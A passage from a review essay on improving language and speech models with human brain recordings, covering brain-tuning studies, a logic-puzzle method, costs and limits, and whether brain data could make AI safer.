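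The effect on BERT's other abilities was small. Schwartz and colleagues tested two tuned models on GLUE, a collection of English-language tests, and reported 13 scores for each. The model that learned first from the magnetic recordings beat the original on 11 scores, and the model that learned from all the recordings together beat it on nine. Most differences were under one point, though one score rose from 61.0 to 65.4. The original's scores came from a published list, and the researchers did not run these tests on a model tuned on mismatched recordings. They concluded only that the tuning did no harm.

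Li and colleagues (2019) and Dapello and colleagues (2022) trained image models with recordings from animals' visual systems. Dapello's group used recordings from macaques. Both groups made their models more robust to adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes.

### Brain-tuning speech models

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, used far more data per person than the logic dataset, which has 70 usable responses per person. Eight people each listened to 6.4 hours of stories from The Moth Radio Hour, which gave 11,543 brain images per person. The researchers tuned three small speech models separately for each listener. The models were Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes incoming sound, each with about 90 million parameters.

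The brain scores of Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT rose by about 30% in language regions on a story left out of the training, while Whisper's did not rise significantly. In all three models, simple sound features accounted for less of the match with brain activity than before.

The models also improved on five of six speech tasks, including transcribing speech and identifying words. On the sixth, recognising emotion, one model did slightly better and two did slightly worse.

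Several controls make it likely that the brain data caused these gains:

- Scans that did not match the audio brought no improvement on the tasks.
- Further training on the audio alone left the models about as good as they had been.
- Training the models to imitate a larger speech model helped somewhat, but generally less than brain-tuning.

Moussa and colleagues conclude that brain-tuning improved the models' understanding of meaning. This conclusion is less certain than the gains themselves, because one of the two tasks that benefited most was identifying speech sounds, which does not obviously require understanding. The researchers treat the task as related to meaning because training the models to imitate text models also improved their performance on it.

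Whisper improved substantially on the tasks even though its brain score in language regions did not. The models Xiao and colleagues trained with NARF showed a similar pattern.

### Bilingual readers

Negi, Oota and Deniz (2025), in *Inducing bias from bilingual brains into language models*, asked whether brain data in one language could help a model with another. Six native Mandarin speakers who were fluent in English read the same 11 stories in both languages. The researchers used seven of the stories to tune an English and a Chinese version of BERT, each on scans of people reading in its own language. They report improvements in both languages, but they count unchanged scores as improvements. Separating the two gives a weaker result:

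| Model and brain data | Language of the tests | Higher | Same | Lower | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 9 | 0 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 4 | 2 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Chinese | English | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.0 |
| English | Chinese | 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.3 |

On average, then, the benefit did not carry over to the other language.

*Brain-informed Fine-tuning for improved multilingual understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that also tuned multilingual models, reported more favourable results. The models improved on eight of nine English tests and all seven Chinese tests when the brain data were in the same language as the test, and on all 16 when the data were in the other language. In a further comparison, data from bilingual people gave better results than data from monolingual people on six of seven tests.

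Such counts do not show how large the gains were. López-Cardona and colleagues describe them as small and inconsistent, and attribute the multilingual models' advantage mainly to their original training on many languages. They also consider the evidence stronger that models become more brain-like through training on several kinds of input, such as text and images, than through brain-tuning.

### Training a model away from the brain

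Models with higher brain scores may be better at language for unrelated reasons, such as having learned from more text. To test whether one causes the other, researchers have to change how well a model matches the brain and see how its language ability changes. Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva did this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* by training models to predict brain activity badly.

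They attached two output layers to a language model. One predicted text, as usual, and the other predicted the brain responses of people reading the same text. The brain layer learned to make its predictions as good as possible, while the model learned to make that layer's task harder. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, each training step was:

φ ← φ − 10η∇L_brain

θ ← θ − η(0.1∇L_text − 10∇L_brain)

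Here φ stands for the brain layer's parameters, θ for the model's parameters and η for the step size. L_text and L_brain are the errors in predicting text and brain activity. The minus sign before the last term makes the model discard information that would help the brain layer, while the text term keeps the model good at predicting words.

The control models went through the same training with the brain images in shuffled order, so the two versions differed only in whether the brain data matched the text. Merlin and Toneva compared a pair only if both models predicted text about equally well and the first predicted brain activity significantly worse.

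They applied this to BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, using two sets of scans, and tested the models on more than 200 language datasets. Overall, the models trained away from the brain did significantly worse. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama but weaker for GPT-2, where it narrowly missed statistical significance with one set of scans (p = 0.055) and the results from the other set were inconsistent. The models trained away from the brain also did worse in each of the five areas of language tested, but none of those differences was significant when averaged over all the models and scans.

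Training in the opposite direction, towards the brain, produced models that beat the control in every combination of model and scans. But the original models, with no extra training, did better in some cases. Training on a few stories may have harmed the models slightly, and the brain data may have made up for some of that harm.

This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, but the cause may not be similarity to the brain. Brain activity during reading depends partly on grammar and meaning, so a model that discards the information that predicts it may also lose information about grammar and meaning. That loss alone would make it do worse on language tests. A useful control would make a model worse at predicting another language model's representations of the same text. If this lowered test scores as much, the effect would not be specific to brain data.

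The tests provide little evidence about the kind of reasoning in the logic study. One category is called reasoning, but the tests measure how well a simple classifier can extract information from a model's representations. The model does not have to work through a problem itself.

### A null result on moral judgement

The closest precedent for the logic study is an attempt to improve moral judgement. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used scans of people who read short scenarios and rated how moral each action was. They trained four models to predict these scans and to classify everyday actions as right or wrong, and compared them with models trained only to classify. These are the average accuracies on the standard test:

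| Model | Moral examples only | Moral examples and brain data |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Accuracy was higher with brain data in two models and lower in the other two. The models' brain scores did not improve significantly. BERT-large's score, for example, fell from 0.217 before training to 0.213 after.

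This null result doesn't rule out a small benefit. Accuracy varied widely between runs, with a reported range of 48.5% to 78.7% for BERT-large with brain data. Xiao and colleagues report an average gain of 2.2 points from adding brain data to training on correct answers, and a gain that small would be very hard to detect amid this variation. The large drop for DeBERTa is also unreliable because it comes from comparing nine runs with three.

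Karpov and colleagues suggest that more data might help. Their study's design may also have made success harder, because the brain scans and the moral examples came from different sets of scenarios. In the logic study, the scans and the correct answers came from the same problems.

*A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports a related failure in the reverse case, using language models to help train a network that decodes electrical recordings of brain activity (EEG). The paper identifies a direction in language models that tracks how pleasant or unpleasant something is, and finds a match in EEG from 123 people watching emotional videos. But using the models in training did not improve the decoding. The paper's explanation is that the network had already learned this direction from ordinary training on the labels. A similarity between brains and models therefore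 doesn't guarantee that either will help train the other.

### Stories or puzzles?

Some recent work uses brain data for purposes other than making models more capable. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) uses brain-tuning to predict recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, and *RABBiT* (2026) uses it to predict fMRI responses to speech. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate from EEG whether a user likes an image and use the estimate to guide an image generator. They aim to help people who have difficulty speaking or typing. Like NARI, their method uses brain data while the model is running, but the data indicates what the user prefers rather than how to solve a problem.

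In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) argues that brain-tuned models are mainly useful for studying the brain. Biologists study mice and fruit flies that they did not design, and Toneva thinks neuroscientists can study language models the same way, by tuning them to resemble the brain more closely, altering parts of them and seeing what changes. Predicting brain activity well is not enough to make a model useful for this. Toneva's group found that text models could predict activity in the auditory cortex, although they had never processed sound. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, and the match disappeared when the researchers disrupted the models' information about word length.

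For this purpose, Toneva prefers recordings of natural activities, such as listening to an audiobook, because they involve perception, language, memory and prediction together. The logic study uses the narrower kind of task that Toneva contrasts with this approach. Which is better depends on the aim, and the designs differ in several ways:

| | Story studies | Logic study |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the scanner | Reading or listening | Judging whether a conclusion follows |
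| Training signal | Responses throughout the story | Mainly responses to problems the model got wrong |
| Aim of training | Predict brain activity better | Correct errors |
| Abilities tested | Speech and language | Deduction |

Because puzzles have correct answers, Xiao and colleagues could choose scans from people who had solved a puzzle and use them where a model had failed. Researchers can't select scans this way when people listen to stories, because a scan doesn't show whether the listener understood a sentence correctly.

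But the stories' lack of a correct answer is also an advantage. Moussa and colleagues tested their models on tasks unrelated to the stories, so the scans could not have contained the answers to those tasks. In the logic study, the brain data may have contained a trace of each person's True or False judgement, which could explain why NARI corrected the models' errors.

Shuffling real scans, as in the story studies, would also be a better control for NARI than the random numbers that Xiao and colleagues used. Shuffling preserves the scans' average and noise, and breaks only the link between scan and problem. Shuffling only among problems with the same answer could also test for a trace of that answer in the scans. If the shuffled scans corrected as many errors as the originals, the corrections could not depend on the details of each problem.

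### How new is the logic study?

Xiao and colleagues call their work "a pioneering demonstration" that brain signals from cognition can directly improve an AI model's performance on a task. As worded, the claim is too broad, because following a story is also cognition, and Moussa and colleagues had already improved speech models using brain scans of people following stories. Moussa and colleagues had similarly claimed to be the first to show that greater similarity to the brain substantially benefits an AI model. That claim depends on whether earlier gains in the robustness of image models count.

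Xiao and colleagues cite the work on images and speech, and say their own advance is using scans from cognitive tasks. But Karpov and colleagues had already tried this with moral judgement, and *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) had extended brain-tuning to social cognition using the television series *Friends*. Andric had also steered a language model with brain data in 2025, before NARI.

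A narrower and more convincing claim is that none of these earlier studies used scans of people solving deductive problems to improve a model's deduction. The method also differs from brain-tuning because it selects scans from people who answered correctly and applies them to the model's errors. This difference might explain why Xiao and colleagues found a benefit where Karpov and colleagues did not, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and scans, so comparing them cannot establish which difference mattered.

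## Could brain signals improve the strongest models?

Probably not with puzzles like the one about Ken and the blons. NARI and NARF both depend on problems that a model gets wrong and people get right, and the strongest models are likely to leave very few of those. The limit is built into the quantity that Xiao and colleagues minimised when they trained models on the correct answers and the brain data together. Leaving out some averaging, it is:

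L = CE − λ Σ Sim(Wx, y)

CE is the model's error measured against the correct answers, and λ sets the weight of the brain data. The sum covers only the problems the model got wrong. For each of these, Sim(Wx, y) is the same score that NARI is designed to raise, calculated for people who answered correctly. If a model gets all 70 problems right, the sum is empty and only ordinary training on the answers remains. Llama3.3-70B-Instruct was close to this, with two errors.

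The best models of late 2026 are far stronger. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), independent mathematicians used several proof checkers the next day and confirmed that all the steps were valid.

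A model that can do this might still get an occasional short puzzle wrong, and a developer could find those mistakes easily by generating a million puzzles with a program and running the model on all of them. The developer could then scan people only on the puzzles the model got wrong. But people would also have to solve those puzzles, and the ten participants got 13.6% of the three-premise problems wrong. Adding premises makes the puzzles harder for people too, and they would probably start failing long before a frontier model did.

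### Which tasks are left?

For a while, puzzle games seemed a more promising place for brain signals to help. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, yet it scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense that reasoning when it grew long, the model solved all six levels of one game. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

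The remaining gap soon narrowed. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newer model scored 62.7% with the standard harness. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A failure like this is a poor target for brain data because better software can fix it without changing the model. A task can also quickly stop being a suitable target. Researchers who spent a year scanning people on these games might have found that models no longer failed at them by the time the scans were done.

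Xiao and colleagues suggest theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. It has its own brain network, so researchers would know where in the brain to look. A standard test is the false-belief story, in which Maxi puts chocolate away and leaves, someone moves it, and the question is where Maxi will look for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that such stories and their answers are all over the internet, so a model that passes may simply have seen them before.

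Small models still have trouble with such tasks. In *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests how models track beliefs, Qwen3 8B scored 51.1 and Llama-3.1 8B scored 54.7 on one measure for false-belief stories. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5 Flash, both from 2025, scored 88.9 and 96.3, so the strongest models may have little left to learn from such stories.

Using theory of mind when interacting with others may be a better target. The survey finds that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither larger models nor the usual ways of improving reasoning reliably help. But both NARI and NARF need a fixed answer so that researchers can tell which scans came from people who got it right. A coordination game has no fixed answer, because the best move depends on what the other player does.

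The little evidence from related brain data is discouraging. Karpov and colleagues used a moral-judgement task that also involved theory of mind, and compared several sets of brain regions, with visual areas as a control. Their models matched the regions of interest no better than they matched the visual areas. The models were small and of an older type, so newer ones might do better.

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) list a wider range of tasks. They think brain data could help most with tasks where people cannot easily label the right answer, as in moral judgement, or explain how they reached it, as in avoiding a car accident. They also include multi-step planning, where the process matters as well as the result, and tasks that involve hidden states such as intent or deceit, which behaviour may not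 reveal.

Logic puzzles don't fit this list well, because a program can label them perfectly. The logic study used those labels to decide which scans to trust and which of the model's answers to correct, and nobody has such labels for many of the tasks on the list. The method is therefore easiest to apply where brain data are least needed, and Xiao and colleagues have not shown how to adapt it to a question like whether an action is wrong.

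They also see a use for brain data in improving small, efficient models, where a shortage of errors would not be a problem. But a larger model could teach these models instead. Llama3.3-70B-Instruct was more accurate than the average participant, and researchers can read its internal representations exactly, with no scanner noise. They could follow the same procedure with those representations in place of the voxel responses. Xiao and colleagues compared the scans with random numbers and coded answers, but not with a stronger model. The larger model might not be the better teacher, because Moussa and colleagues found that brain-tuning a speech model generally helped more than training it to imitate a larger one.

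### What would the data cost?

At 10 to 12 seconds per problem, each person in the logic dataset spent only about 13 minutes on the problems, or a little over two hours for all ten people combined. Mineault and colleagues argue that improving a large model will probably take at least tens of hours of recording from each person, and ideally hundreds, because noise makes it hard to estimate how brain activity relates to a model's representations. Ten hours at the same pace would give about 3,300 problems per person, though people may struggle to concentrate for that long.

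Brain scanning is expensive because it needs a dedicated room, technicians and coolant for the magnet, while a program can generate thousands of logic problems with correct answers for almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues found that brain data still helped one model when they added up to 192 generated problems to its training, but this is a small number, since a program could just as easily generate 100,000.

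Mineault and colleagues propose judging brain data by how much information they provide per dollar, compared with recording what people do. They put speech at about 39 bits per second and cite an estimate that many other kinds of behaviour reach at most 10. They then collected the best reported rates for devices that decode brain activity, including these:

| Recording method | Task | Bits per second |
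|---|---|---|
| Electrodes implanted in the brain | Decoding speech | 13.33 |
| fMRI | Decoding text | 6.95 |
| EEG | Free spelling | 1.31 |
| EEG with flickering displays | Free spelling | 16.86 |
| MEG with flickering displays | Decoding what people see | 4.53 |

The figures for flickering displays have little bearing on reasoning, because they rely on the brain's rhythmic response to the flicker. On the other figures, fMRI does fairly well, but because it is expensive to run, Mineault and colleagues recommend it mainly for showing that an idea works. For larger datasets they favour implanted electrodes, electrodes on the brain's surface, and functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow with sound waves. Ultrasound is still at an early stage, with a reported rate of 0.087 bits per second.

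These rates are a rough guide at best, because they measure how fast a device can recover a word, picture or movement, not how much a model could learn from a scan. For a True or False problem, the correct answer is worth at most one bit, and a program can supply it for free. A scan is worth paying for only if it contains useful information beyond that answer, and it is still uncertain whether this is the case for NARI.

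The scanning cost per model falls if many models can use the same scans, as in the logic study. But stronger models make fewer errors, so less of the dataset is useful to them.

### Is the computing expensive?

The computation required is the smaller problem. Calculating a direction takes little more than multiplying by the table of weights W. Nearly all of NARI's computation goes into checking the answer, which requires running the whole model up to 40 times per scan. A model that writes out its reasoning has to generate the full chain of thought again for each check.

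The general direction needs no such checks, so the model runs at almost its normal speed. NARF adds no computation after training, because its changes are in the parameters.

Access is a bigger obstacle for the strongest models. Outside researchers can use these methods only on models whose parameters are public, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the parameters of their best models.

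### Why longer reasoning needs faster recordings

The puzzles suit fMRI because people answered most of them within one to three seconds, so researchers can treat each judgement as a single event. They know it began when the conclusion appeared on the screen.

A long chain of reasoning has no such markers. If someone draws two inferences a second apart, the two slow blood responses overlap almost completely. GLMSingle would need the start time of each inference to separate them, and nobody can see when a person moves from one to the next.

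Even in reading studies, where researchers know when each word appears, fMRI is coarse. In one of the datasets used for *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, people saw a new word every half second and the scanner took an image every two seconds, so each image spanned four words.

Xiao and colleagues suggest EEG and MEG for longer reasoning because both can follow changes within a few thousandths of a second. But each sensor on or near the scalp picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain, which makes it harder to isolate the reasoning regions. With EEG, researchers would lose much of the location information that the logic study depends on.

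Better timing would also not solve the problem of matching a person's steps to a model's. People skip steps, go back, or take them in a different order, while a model produces its reasoning one token at a time at its own pace. For the model that wrote out its reasoning, Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over the whole text. A study could keep some of the order by showing the premises one at a time and comparing the person with the model after each. Both would then have the same information at every comparison, although the person might still be working on an earlier premise.

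Mineault and colleagues suggest a more ambitious design. A language model would learn to generate hidden "brain tokens", which represent the brain activity of a person working on the problem, and then use them to write its answer. They present this as a form of process supervision, which trains a model on the steps towards an answer as well as the answer itself. Xiao and colleagues use the same term for their own approach, but it fits loosely at best, because they have only one brain pattern per problem.

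### Would brain data make AI safer?

Xiao and colleagues end their abstract by looking forward to "more robust and cognitively aligned AI". "Aligned" has two meanings. In brain research, a model is aligned with the brain if its representations resemble brain activity. In AI safety, a system is aligned if it does what people intend and doesn't pursue harmful goals. A model could be aligned in one sense but not the other.

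The study provides no evidence about the second sense, because the researchers did not test whether the models became more honest or less willing to help with harmful requests. They measured accuracy on logic, and used tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and programming to check that training had not damaged other abilities. The evidence about the first sense is mixed, because training did not consistently raise the standard brain score.

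Mineault and colleagues argue that training on brain activity might make models behave more dependably. People are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without disaster and cooperate. AI developers already train models on human behaviour, but a model can learn to imitate behaviour through shortcuts that fail when conditions change. Brain activity reflects how a person reaches a decision, so training on it might give a model a process closer to the human one.

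One objection is that people are not very safe, since they wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. Mineault and colleagues accept that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce these faults, so they propose copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. That is sensible, but it assumes that researchers can separate good properties from bad ones in a brain recording. In the logic study they could do so crudely, by discarding the scans of people who answered wrongly. It is much less clear how they would identify the brain activity of someone cooperating for the right reasons.

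So far, there is little evidence that brain signals could improve the strongest models. In their 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues wrote that nobody had clearly shown that brain data brings a benefit directly relevant to AI safety. The one attempt they discuss is the null result on moral judgement, which they think may be due to too little data. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva cite the roadmap and repeat the idea that brain-aligned models may be safer, but their experiments test only language ability.

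Some of the better evidence in the roadmap comes from people's behaviour rather than their brain activity. In one line of work, researchers tuned vision models using people's judgements of which images were most alike, and the models then coped better with unfamiliar kinds of images. In another, people clicked on the important parts of a picture, and models trained to attend to those parts became harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the image. Neither method needed a scanner, so brain data would also have to work better than these cheaper methods.

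Mineault and colleagues also say they prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI systems can do. Better deduction makes a model more capable and might make it more reliable, but it would be just as useful to a model with bad aims.

A later essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that safety researchers should study a different part of the brain. It draws on the work of Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who divides the brain into two systems. A learning system, which includes the cortex, builds knowledge and makes plans. A steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards and instincts that determine which goals the learning system develops.

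The steering system has no concept of a scientist, yet people feel shame when they make a mistake in front of one they admire. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning system learn to predict the steering system's reactions, and so connect learned ideas to innate feelings. If that is right, scans of the reasoning regions used in the logic study, which are mostly in the cortex, might help a model reason better but are a poor source of information about human values.

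Byrnes acknowledges that the details of this theory are far from proven. He also concedes that it has little relevance to AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, because he is writing about future systems built more like the brain.
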